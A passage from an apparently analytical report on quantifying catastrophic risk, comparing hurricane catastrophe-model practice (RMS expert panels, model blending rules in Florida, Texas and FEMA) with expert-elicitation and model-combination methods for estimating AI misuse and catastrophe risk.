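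The experts may still have known a great deal. If they had all put their tiddlywinks on the three lowest models, the forecast would have fallen sharply. But when a panel spreads its preferences widely, whoever compiles the list of models largely decides the result, so a second panel that gives the same result adds little evidence.

A broker told St. John that many insurers set the reduction aside, although they had been quick to adopt the five-year view when it raised loss estimates. RMS skipped the next annual review and by late 2010 had removed the expert panel from its method. It later averaged 13 statistical models, giving more weight to those that had best predicted sample periods from the past. RMS reported that its forecast for 2017 to 2021 was 1% below the long-run rate for all hurricanes and 6% below it for major ones, the first time the forecast had fallen below the long-run rate.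 The later method could therefore lower the estimate as well as raise it, although RMS still decided which models to include and how to test them.

### Eleven hurricanes forecast, four landfalls

RMS's first five-year model implied at least 11 US hurricane landfalls from 2006 to 2010. Four hurricanes struck, none of them in Florida. RMS's forecasts also implied losses of $67.2bn, while actual losses were $15.2bn, according to figures from Clark's new firm reported by Artemis.

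RMS replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that its models estimate an average annual rate and do not predict the number of landfalls in a particular five-year period. That is correct, but some outcomes are still much less likely than others under a given average rate. If hurricanes strike independently and the expected number over five years is 11, the chance of four or fewer is about 1.5%. At the long-run rate of roughly 8.5 in five years, the chance is about 7%.

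Four landfalls were therefore surprising under either view, but they were about four times as likely under the long-run rate. Someone who had thought RMS's forecast three times as likely to be right as the long-run average would now slightly favour the average. The same report assumed average losses of $10bn a year, or $50bn over the period, so the long-run estimate was also more than three times the actual losses.

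The evidence is weaker if busy and quiet years cluster, as the dispute over the Atlantic suggests they do. In the abstract of a 2009 paper, Pielke argues that some of the many available forecasts will beat the historical average by luck, and that it would take decades to tell luck from skill. It would take about 60 years to tell a rate of 0.63 major hurricane landfalls a year from a rate of 0.90 with reasonable confidence.

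Pielke recommends starting from the historical record and stating any departure from it separately. RMS could have published 0.63 a year from the record and a further 0.27 from its panel. Insurers could then have accepted the first figure and argued about the second.

### What to ask about a panel

A reviewer should first ask who chose the experts. According to St. John, RMS's four scientists all believed that hurricane activity was rising, although the field was divided on the question, so RMS could have predicted the direction of their answer. A reviewer should ask for the selection criteria and the names of everyone invited, including those who declined. It would be even better if someone with no stake in the answer invited the experts.

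The options shown to the experts should include the historical baseline, and the experts should be able to add a question or reject every option. Pielke's experiment also provides an easy test. If random answers produce nearly the same estimate as the experts' answers, the estimate depends mostly on the organisers' choice of options.

The weights given to experts need a similar check. The organisers should publish an equally weighted estimate alongside the one they prefer, so that readers can see how much the weighting changed the result.

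Finally, the organisers should record each expert's answers and reasons before and after any discussion. The surviving accounts of the Bermuda meeting differ on two basic points that a full record would settle. Boissonnade and colleagues give an increase of about 35% for major hurricanes, while St. John's figures imply 43%. Boissonnade and colleagues also describe an independent facilitator as part of the process, while Shah says an independent moderator was introduced in 2007.

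### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects expert opinion through the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the material and answers alone, giving written reasons. The group then discusses the answers, especially where they differ widely. Each expert submits a revised answer, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence.

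For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within that range. Organisers ask for all four numbers to reduce overconfidence. For example, one expert might give a range of 20% to 60%, a best guess of 35% and a confidence of 80%, while another might give the same range with only 55% confidence. An average of their best guesses would not show this difference.

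In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the protocol to estimate the chance that a criminal gang would complete one step of a cyberattack, which was to develop and deploy malware against a large company after tricking its way in. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI. Murray and colleagues then showed cybersecurity experts five exercises from Cybench, a benchmark drawn from hacking competitions. The fastest human teams had solved them in times ranging from 7 minutes to 5½ hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success with an AI model that could reliably solve that exercise but none harder.

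The experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the organisers had split the experts into two groups that reached different conclusions. The published answers for the fourth exercise show how this happened.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
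|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together and moved the groups further apart. If the organisers had recruited only group B, they would have reported 33% with perfect agreement. The organisers had spread colleagues from the same organisation across the groups rather than sorting people by opinion, so a participant's final answer may have depended partly on which group they joined. With only five people, chance could also explain much of the difference.

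The groups' reasons are more useful than their averages. Group A thought many gangs lack technical skill, so a capable AI model would help them a lot. Group B thought competition exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. An experiment comparing people working with and without AI, known as an uplift study, could provide evidence on this.

Discussion also seems to have corrected at least one mistake. On the easiest exercise, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after the discussion, close to everyone else's. However, the experts had only five minutes to discuss each exercise, and some said that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time. Organisers could avoid this ordering effect by giving each expert the exercises in a different random order.

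Several experts also asked what defences the company had and how long the gang could take. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. A reviewer should therefore check that the experts understood the question the same way before treating a gap between their answers as a disagreement about risk.

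### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's full method puts such estimates into a larger calculation. Modellers choose attack scenarios, then break each one down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. They use incident reports and past cases to estimate what each value would be without AI. They then choose benchmarks that could indicate how much AI helps attackers, and experts estimate how each value would change as AI models solve harder tasks. The sixth step is the repeated random draw described earlier, which turns the experts' ranges into a distribution of yearly losses.

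Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI. This follows Pielke's advice, since a critic can see how much of the total comes from past incidents and how much from opinions about AI. They also tested whether their review of the baseline would catch errors, by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities after falsifying three and rewriting the reasons to match. The expert objected to all three, and each time leaned towards the original value. This is a good test for more organisers to copy, though it involved only one expert, who knew that some values might be false. A stricter version would give no warning and count how many of the genuine estimates the expert disputed.

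*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack but used a human panel for only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The panel had ten values to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert faced up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine may not be typical, since people who already take the danger seriously may be more willing to spend weeks on it. A shorter questionnaire can attract many more people, as Saeri and colleagues showed with their 272 experts, but it cannot go into the same detail.

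The individual answers revealed problems that an average would have hidden. One expert gave a value a third as high as the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Experts with low correlations may be overconfident, although an expert who is right when the group is wrong would also have a low correlation.

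Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that other experts can say which values they dispute, something RMS's critics could not easily do.

### Language models as experts

Human panels are too slow for the thousands of values that the nine scenarios need, so SaferAI also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The researchers had earlier tested whether experts simulated this way could tell from a description how long human teams had needed for a Cybench exercise, and whether they expected more capable AI to help attackers more. They had also tested whether the simulated experts' estimates changed sensibly with stronger attackers or better defences, and whether those estimates resembled human experts' estimates.

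The simulated experts passed all four tests, but only the first compared their answers with known facts, and a language model may have seen those facts in training. The second and third tests show that the answers are coherent, but badly wrong estimates could also be coherent. In the fourth, the simulated experts' answers were close to those of one of the two human groups in the benchmark study. The two groups' answers were so far apart that many different answers would have been close to one of them.

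The ransomware scenario was a harder test. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. If the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars lost per attack are each 30% too low, the estimated loss is 66% too low. The model had also been told that an AI system that could solve a harder task could solve all the easier ones too, but it sometimes predicted less help from the more capable system. One human expert reviewed all of the model's estimates for implausible values.

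*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) ran a stricter comparison with known answers. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study, so the two projects are not fully independent. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With the two most advanced models they tried, the estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When they concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, so the simulated experts were relying on knowledge about particular agents. The simulated experts' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

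Giving one model five invented personalities does not produce five independent experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different personalities on the same model gave first answers 2.4 points apart on average. After they received a summary of the panel's views, the gap fell to 0.5 points. The same personality on two different models was still 4.4 points apart. A reviewer should therefore ask for estimates from several companies' models. This would also reduce a conflict of interest, since an AI developer's own product may be used to estimate the danger of similar products.

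Simulated panels do leave an unusually complete record, and organisers can easily question them again. RMS could not have reconvened its four scientists in Bermuda every time someone found a question ambiguous. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts gave ransom figures that were far too low. Their written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the average payment of $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay, when the question concerned only victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got figures much closer to the human estimates.

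### Scoring experts on known answers

Organisers can also test human experts before deciding how much weight to give them. In the best-known method, from the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer a set of questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each question, they give a median, a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. The table compares two invented experts with this ideal.

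| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Expert B's ranges missed nine of the 20 answers, when they should have missed about two. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly only about 0.1% of the time, but would do at least as badly as expert A 97% of the time. Cooke's method uses these percentages as calibration scores. It multiplies each by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could always be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product determines each expert's weight, so expert B would receive almost none, even if he or she were famous or persuasive.

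The weights do not always change the result much. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under rapid warming, the median with performance weights was close to the 120 mm that the researchers got by weighting the specialists equally.

The method works best when the test questions call for the same skill as the real question. Ice specialists can answer test questions about recent measurements of the ice sheets they are forecasting. RMS could score its 13 models on past hurricane seasons, although the models' designers may have known how those seasons turned out. No comparable questions exist for an AI catastrophe. Organisers can ask about benchmark scores or the number of cyberattacks, but an expert who predicts these well may be poor at judging how a government would respond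 to an AI system that escaped control.

In the existential risk tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no significant correlation with forecasts of long-term risk. If that holds generally, weighting forecasters by short-term accuracy will make the long-term estimate less stable, because it will depend mostly on fewer people, without systematically moving it up or down. If one of ten experts earns half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the average is only as stable as an equally weighted average of between three and four people. Equal weights are the safer choice unless the organisers can show that the questions used to score the experts resemble the long-term ones.

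SaferAI hopes to find closer test questions by publishing predictions before uplift studies report their results. One of its scenarios also predicts that ransomware attacks combining encryption with data theft will increase greatly once AI models can solve every task in BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. Security companies should be able to see such an increase, but they might struggle to tell how much of it AI caused, because attackers and AI models are changing at the same time.

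Conditional forecasts make part of an estimate checkable in a similar way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risks, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Anyone can check whether a model has matched the virologists, but the fivefold increase depends on what people with access to the model would do next, which a virologist may know little about.

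## Combining several estimates into one

An insurer may get a different loss from every hurricane model it licenses, but it has to file one set of rates and hold one amount of capital. Similarly, a government with several AI risk estimates has to make one decision about whether a developer may release a system. Many insurers rely on a single model, while others combine several, usually by averaging. Whether they average the losses or the probabilities can change the decision.

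### Averaging losses or averaging probabilities

Insurers can combine catastrophe models by averaging either the losses the models estimate for the same return period (severity blending) or the probabilities they estimate for the same loss (frequency blending). The two methods are very unlikely to give the same result, as Calder, Couper and Lo point out in *Catastrophe Model Blending* (2013).

Take two invented models of large hurricane losses, where p is the annual chance of a loss of at least x billion dollars:

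Model A: p = 0.01 × (30/x)²

Model B: p = 0.01 × (90/x)²

Model A's 1-in-100-year loss is $30bn and model B's is $90bn. Severity blending averages the two losses, which gives $60bn. Frequency blending averages the two models' probabilities of a loss of at least x billion dollars, which gives p = 0.01 × 4,500/x². Setting p to 1% gives a blended 1-in-100-year loss of about $67bn. An insurer that holds only $60bn is therefore less safe than severity blending implies. The chance of a loss that large is 0.25% under model A and 2.25% under model B, so if the models are equally likely to be right, it is 1.25%, or about once in 80 years.

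Frequency blending does not always give the higher figure. Suppose model B still had a 1-in-100-year loss of $90bn, but the chance of losing at least $60bn was only 1.2% in model B and 0.2% in model A. The average would be 0.7%, so the 1-in-100-year loss under frequency blending would be less than $60bn.

The gap is often small with real models. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014) includes this comparison for one set of insured property, with equal weights.

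| Return period | Model A | Model B | Severity blend | Frequency blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $0.73m | $0.32m | $0.53m | $0.46m |
| 100 years | $12.5m | $7.8m | $10.1m | $10.0m |
| 1,000 years | $46.5m | $70.3m | $58.4m | $55.8m |
| 10,000 years | $93.6m | $253.6m | $173.6m | $191.5m |

Averaging the models' curves in either direction gives the same average annual loss, $0.41m. The choice of method therefore hardly affects a premium based on the average annual loss, but it can affect the capital an insurer holds against very rare losses.

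The two methods also have different justifications. Frequency blending treats each model's weight as the probability that the model is right, and follows from the rules of probability. Calder and colleagues explain severity blending as a way to limit the damage from being wrong. If one model gives a loss of 100 and another gives 200, an insurer that plans for 150 will probably be wrong, but not by much. AIR Worldwide's *Catastrophe Risk Management* rejects simple averages of model results as statistically invalid, because each result represents a whole probability distribution.

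Calder and colleagues illustrate the problem with a river crossing, adapted from an example by Leonard Smith, a co-author of *Escape from model-land*. Suppose three surveys each show a channel two metres deep, but in different places, and a depth of half a metre everywhere else. Averaging the depths gives a river that is never more than one metre deep. Someone who could not swim might wade in, although all three surveys show that the crossing would be fatal. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a one-in-three chance of deep water at each of the three places. Neither method accounts for a strong current that no surveyor measured.

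### Blending by event and by component

An insurer can do frequency blending event by event, by simulating thousands of years and drawing half of them from each model's event set. The blended set still consists of particular storms, so the insurer can work out which of its policies each storm affects and how much its reinsurers would pay. The $60bn from severity blending doesn't correspond to any particular storm, so the insurer can't apply a reinsurance contract to it. This is one of the main reasons Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending.

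Event blending is harder when one division of an insurer uses model A for homes and another uses model B for offices. If the insurer drew storms from the two models separately, a simulated hurricane could destroy homes in Miami but leave the offices next door intact. The insurer would then underestimate how often the worst combined losses occur. The Casualty Actuarial Society suggests pairing similar storms, for example by matching the storm that causes model A's 250-year loss in a region with the storm that causes model B's 250-year loss there.

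Component blending combines parts of different models. In one of the society's examples, an insurer prefers model A for wind and model B for storm surge. Surge adds 18.5% to the average annual loss in model A but only 6% in model B. The insurer could raise every storm's wind loss by 6%, but that would add surge damage to storms that cause none. A better method is to keep about a third of the surge loss that model A gives each storm, since 6 is about a third of 18.5. Both methods give an average annual loss of $24.1m, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $494m with the first and $475m with the second.

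An insurer can adjust storm frequency in the same way. In another example, a model's near-term forecast has 25% more landfalls than its long-term average, much like the RMS forecast from Bermuda, but the insurer expects an increase of only 13%. It therefore moves each storm's annual rate 52% of the way from the long-term figure to the near-term one. A reviewer can then see how much of the forecast the insurer accepted.

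Combining parts of different vendors' models is risky because a vendor may have built its parts to fit one another. If a vendor's wind speeds are too low and it has calibrated its damage functions to real claims, those functions will be too high, and the two errors will roughly cancel. An insurer that combined the same damage functions with another vendor's accurate wind speeds would overestimate its losses.

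### Rules and formulas in use

Rating agencies were early supporters of averaging. A.M. Best's basic approach was a straight average of the models an insurer submitted, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Ratings Could Suffer for Single Model Users, A.M. Best Analyst Says* (2011). An insurer could use a weighted average if it persuaded A.M. Best that one model suited it better. Standard & Poor's also favoured using several models, partly to discourage what it called "model shopping."

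These averages were not comparable between insurers, since one insurer's could come from models A and B and another's from C and D. A critic in PropertyCasualty360's *How Can Rating Agencies Better Gauge Carrier Cat Risk Exposure* (2011) objected that A.M. Best was comparing companies that had used different models and model versions. The critic wrote that differences in models and data typically changed loss estimates by 100% to 200% or more. A.M. Best still declined to favour any model when Burtone (2023) stressed, in *Incorporating Catastrophe Models into the Rating Analysis*, that its analysts were not model auditors.

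Florida was slower to accept blending. Its insurance regulator did not permit it in 2014, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 418* (2023) proposed letting home insurers base their rates on a straight or weighted average of two or more accepted hurricane models. The rule now in force, in the Florida Statutes' *Rate standards* (2025), adds two conditions. An insurer must use the same average throughout the state, which prevents it from choosing the blend that gives the highest rate in each region. If the weights are unequal, it must also show that they lead to a reasonable, adequate and fair rate.

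Because averaging is optional, an insurer that wants the highest accepted estimate can still submit just the model that produces it. Only a requirement to average every accepted model would prevent this. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026) proposed such a requirement, but for the state's catastrophe fund, not insurers.

That fund, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses and already uses an unusual average, which weights each model's estimate by its rank. For 2026, its consultants ranked six accepted models by the annual loss each predicted for the fund. The fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) gives the weights, from lowest estimate to highest, as 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

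Suppose the six estimates are $0.6bn, $0.8bn, $0.9bn, $1.0bn, $1.2bn and $2.1bn. Their straight average is $1.1bn, and the fund's weights give about $1.0bn. If the vendor with the highest estimate doubled it to $4.2bn, the straight average would rise by $350m but the fund's figure by only $105m. The formula makes prices more stable and gives vendors less influence. But it takes no account of quality, so the best of the six models would get a weight of only 5% if its estimate were the highest.

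The fund uses different weights for different purposes. When it divides the cost among ZIP codes and types of building, it gives four of the models a quarter of the weight each. Its consultants warn that changing the main weights could have a much larger effect on estimates of losses too big for the fund to cover, so they publish a second loss curve with equal weights, which may be more stable for those losses. Outsiders cannot work out how much the weights matter because the fund keeps each model's results confidential.

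Changing the list of models can also change prices. The fund used five models in 2025, then dropped one and added two for 2026. Its consultants named this change as one of three major influences on rates. To soften the effect, they limited changes in the price factors for construction types to 10%, down from 15% for most buildings and 20% for mobile homes the year before.

Texas gives the extreme estimates more influence than Florida does. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which insures coastal property against wind and hail, uses four models to estimate its 1-in-50-year loss. The highest and lowest estimates get 20% of the weight each and the middle two get 30% each, according to TWIA (2025). The two extremes therefore get 40% in total, compared with 10% in Florida. This method produced an estimate of $4.3bn for 2026, which TWIA used to decide how much reinsurance to buy.

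FEMA's *Risk Rating 2.0 Methodology and Data Sources* (2021) describes a different approach, used in the federal flood insurance programme. FEMA, which runs the programme, first chose a target for total losses. Its consultants rescaled three vendors' estimates so that each added up to that target, then averaged the results when setting rates for local areas. The models therefore influenced how the programme divided its costs but not the total.

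Rescaling the models to the same total loss gives them equal weight in estimating how losses are divided among places. Suppose one vendor predicts national losses of $2bn, with 20% of them in a certain state, and another predicts $4bn, with 40% in that state. Averaging the dollar figures puts 33% of the losses there, because the vendor with the higher total counts for more. Rescaling both totals to $3bn before averaging makes the state's share 30%. A reviewer could likewise rescale AI risk estimates used to divide a safety budget among several dangers, so that forecasters who expect more harm overall don't have more influence over the division.

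None of these formulas bases its weights on how accurate each model has been, and the historical record would make that difficult. The Casualty Actuarial Society compared an RMS model with adjusted claims from Florida hurricanes between 1992 and 2005. The model's total was about 3% below the claims, but its estimate was 73% too low for Hurricane Ivan and 33% too high for Frances and Jeanne combined. Hurricane Andrew accounted for half of all the losses, so weighting models by how closely they matched the total would mostly reward vendors for reproducing one storm they all knew about.

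### Three objections to averaging

Critics of blending argue that a poor model can spoil a good one. Calder and colleagues agree that the models need to be good to begin with, and say that an insurer which finds one model clearly superior should use it alone. But insurers often can't tell which model is best. Suppose the true loss is $100m and two models give $80m and $140m. The average is wrong by $10m, while an insurer that picked a model at random would be wrong by $30m on average. If the models gave $110m and $190m, the average would be wrong by $50m. Picking at random would also be wrong by $50m on average, but with a chance of being wrong by $90m. Averaging is therefore sensible unless the insurer has good evidence that one model is better.

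An analyst can also repair or remove bad results before averaging. FEMA's consultants found that one tsunami model gave extremely high losses for many homes. The vendor agreed that the model's grid of squares about 132 metres wide was too coarse to be reliable near the water. The consultants removed the suspect homes before using the model. They also left two flood models out of the analysis of areas behind levees, because nobody could rerun those models with FEMA's assumptions about levee failure.

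A second objection is that an average hides the range of estimates. The Casualty Actuarial Society shows estimates of the 1-in-100-year loss for Florida homes from four models accepted under the 2009 standards, with 95% uncertainty bands.

| Model | Central estimate | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | $50.6bn | $48.4bn to $52.7bn |
| RMS | $47.5bn | $25.8bn to $74.5bn |
| EQECAT | $56.3bn | $17.9bn to $103.2bn |
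| Applied Research Associates | $62.1bn | $43.0bn to $145.7bn |

The average of the central estimates is $54bn, which is above AIR's entire range and does not show that another vendor considers $140bn possible. An insurer can address this by publishing the separate estimates beside the average. Frequency blending also helps, because a high estimate from one model still raises the blended chance of an extreme loss.

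The objection that is hardest to answer concerns shared assumptions. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models but does nothing about an error they all make. Suppose n models are equally uncertain, each with an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If five models have equally variable and uncorrelated errors, the average of their estimates has a fifth of the variance of a single estimate. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.7, the average has (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5, or 0.76, of that variance. Averaging about 1.3 independent models would do as well (1/0.76), and the typical error is only 13% smaller than with one model.

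| Correlation between errors | Independent models that five are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the earlier example of a flaw in the federal storm database, the shared error was about 30% and each vendor's own error about 10%. The vendors' errors therefore have a correlation of 0.9, so adding more vendors would barely reduce the error of the combined estimate. Nobody can measure this correlation from the models' estimates alone, because a shared error moves all of them together.

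This is a reason to look for models that differ, not to rely on one model, since the average of equally good models is never less accurate than a typical one of them. If an insurer with one model added a second that was equally good, and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the average would have a variance of 0.85s². If it instead added an unrelated model with typical errors 50% larger, the variance would be 0.81s², so the less accurate model would help more. For an AI risk estimate, a reviewer may therefore learn more from one careful critic with different data than from five more experts who have read the same papers.

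### Combining AI risk estimates

The two invented assessors who worked through a four-step argument put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 9.9%. Their average is 5.0%. Many forecasters would instead take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 9.9% means odds of about 1 to 9.1. The square root of 999 times 9.1 is about 95, so the combined odds are about 1 to 95, or a probability of about 1.04%. A regulator that rejected systems with a risk above 2% would reject this system if it used the average and approve it if it used the geometric mean.

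Averaging the probabilities is the equivalent of frequency blending. It is correct if one assessor's account is right and each is equally likely to be. The result depends mostly on how much weight the pessimist gets. If the pessimist had only a 10% chance of being right, the combined estimate would be 1.08%, almost the same as the geometric result.

The geometric mean suits a different case, where both assessors are estimating the same quantity and their errors multiply the odds up or down. It also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a test result triples the odds of catastrophe for both assessors. With the geometric mean, the answer is 3.1% whether they combine their estimates before or after updating on the test. With the simple average, it is 13.6% if they combine first and 12.5% if they update first.

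However, the geometric mean gives different answers depending on how assessors divide the risk. Suppose the first assessor's 0.1% consists of 0.05% for accidents and 0.05% for deliberate misuse, and the second's 9.9% consists of 0.9% and 9%. Combining each part separately and adding the results gives 0.91%, while combining the totals gives 1.04%. The simple average is 5.0% either way.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to estimates close to zero. If the first assessor said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the combined estimate would fall from 1.04% to 0.03%, while the simple average would barely move. Few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, and in the public survey that accompanied the existential risk tournament, people gave far lower answers when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Changing the form of the question could therefore shift a geometric mean by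 a large factor.

Evidence from ordinary forecasting favours combining estimates as odds. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues tested a method that takes the geometric mean of the odds and then moves the resulting probability further from 50%. It beat several common alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The extra step makes sense when each forecaster is too cautious because they have only part of the evidence, but it can drastically lower the estimate of a small risk. For example, raising combined odds of 1 to 95 to the power of 1.5 lowers the probability from 1.04% to 0.11%, almost exactly the optimist's figure.

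The tournament's AI questions slightly favour the simple average instead. For the four results that AI systems later achieved, the simple average of the experts' and superforecasters' medians gives higher probabilities than the geometric mean, and so scores better. But even if the four results are treated as independent, together they favour the simple average by odds of only 1.6 to 1. And any rule that raises low probabilities will score better on events that happened and worse on events that didn't.

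Many surveys report the median, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers but can hide a large disagreement. If 11 of 20 experts say 1% and nine say 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 23%. The Florida fund's weights are a compromise between a mean and a median, and a survey organiser could use similar weights.

Reviewers also have to decide whether to combine final estimates or individual steps, the AI equivalent of component blending. The four steps in the invented argument give these results.

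| Rule | Combine the final estimates | Combine each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 1.4% |

Taking simple averages of the assessors' estimates for each step and then combining them gives less than half the risk that averaging their final estimates gives. One assessor was more pessimistic at every step, and averaging the final estimates keeps that pattern. Averaging each step mixes one assessor's optimism about safeguards with the other's pessimism about AI systems' goals, as though opinions on the two were unrelated. That would be reasonable if the assessors had expertise in different steps, but misleading if their answers all came from a single view of how dangerous AI is.

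The simple average seems better for combining estimates from rival camps. The tournament's experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds in four months, which suggests that they disagreed about how the world works instead of making random errors around a shared view. The geometric mean or the median is more suitable for a panel whose members share a basic view and are estimating one narrow quantity, such as a criminal gang's chance of deploying malware. The organisers should choose the rule before they see the answers, because a fivefold difference between the results would let them pick the one they prefer.

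### Acting on the range

Even a well-chosen average does not settle how cautious to be. Actuaries often deal with conflicting estimates by starting from the expected loss and adding a rough margin, such as 25%. Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, apply a rule that calculates the margin from the range of models and the insurer's attitude to uncertainty. In its simplest form, for an insurer with no other business, the rule is:

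Premium = expected loss + (cost of capital × capital held)

The expected loss is an average over all the models. The capital is the smallest amount x for which:

α × (highest modelled chance of losing more than x) + (1 − α) × (lowest modelled chance) ≤ 1 in 200

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight the insurer gives to the most pessimistic model. With an α of 1, the insurer holds enough capital to meet the limit under that model, and with an α of 0 it considers only the most optimistic one. For the two invented hurricane models and a 1-in-100 limit, the insurer would hold $67bn with an α of 0.5, $82bn with 0.8 and $90bn with 1. If capital costs 10% a year, moving from 0.5 to 1 adds $2.3bn to the annual premium.

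The value of α expresses how much the insurer minds not knowing, so two insurers with identical beliefs can reasonably choose different values. It looks like a model weight, but a weight expresses how likely the insurer thinks a model is to be right.

Dietz and Niehörster tested the rule on about 5 million homes in Florida, with 15 models of future hurricane activity, and on 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, with six assumptions about how well they were built. The table gives the annual premiums. The blended figures are approximate because they come from the adjustments that Dietz and Niehörster say would raise each blend to the premium for an α of 0.5.

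| Method | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest single model | $8.8bn | $0.47m |
| Frequency blend, equal weights | about $9.8bn | about $0.72m |
| Severity blend, equal weights | about $10.5bn | about $0.86m |
| Range rule, α = 0.5 | $11.3bn | $0.93m |
| Range rule, α = 1 | $13.6bn | $1.33m |
| Highest single model | $16.3bn | $1.4m |

Both blends gave lower premiums than the range rule with an α of 0.5. In Florida, the frequency blend's premium was lower than those from 12 of the 15 individual models. Dietz and Niehörster conclude that an insurer that blends models may be showing little aversion to uncertainty, or even a preference for it, without having decided to.

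The result depends heavily on outliers. One Florida model, which predicts hurricanes from sea temperatures, gave far higher losses than the rest. Without it, the severity blend gives $10.11bn and the range rule $10.07bn, so the difference nearly disappears, although the frequency blend is still lower at $9.3bn. With all 15 models, equal weighting gives the outlier a fifteenth of the weight, while an α of 0.5 gives the worst model half, so a higher premium is expected. Dietz and Niehörster acknowledge that 0.5 is neutral only when the models are spread symmetrically, which these were not. The comparison therefore shows how little influence equal weights give the worst model, but it doesn't show that insurers should give it more.

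In Dominica, the severity blend would exceed the range rule at 0.5 only if an insurer gave a weight of more than 28% to the most pessimistic assumption, that the homes had no storm protection. With a frequency blend, the weight would have to be more than 69%. An engineer could inspect some of the homes and judge whether such weights were reasonable, which would be more useful than debating how cautious the insurer is.

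The rule could make a regulator's caution about AI explicit. With estimates of 0.1% and 9.9% and a limit of 2%, a system would pass only if the regulator gave the higher estimate less than about 19% of the weight. Developers and critics could then argue openly about that weight. As in insurance, the regulator could use the average for purposes such as budgeting for emergency response, and the range to decide how large a safety margin to require.

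But the rule uses only the highest and lowest estimates. In the Florida example, removing any other model hardly changed the capital requirement. Anyone who wanted to delay an AI system could therefore submit a very high estimate, and a regulator with a high α would have to act on it. The true risk might also lie outside the range. Dietz and Niehörster accept that an insurer that suspects this may still need a rough extra margin.

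Someone therefore has to decide which estimates are plausible enough to include before anyone can use the range. For hurricane models in Florida, insurers can rely on the Florida Commission to do this.

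## Public review against written standards in Florida

The Florida Commission decides which hurricane models insurers may use to justify their rates, but it doesn't rank the models. An insurer must use an accepted model without adjusting it, according to the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025). The state's catastrophe fund must also use accepted models where feasible. The insurance regulator still makes the final decision on each insurer's rates.

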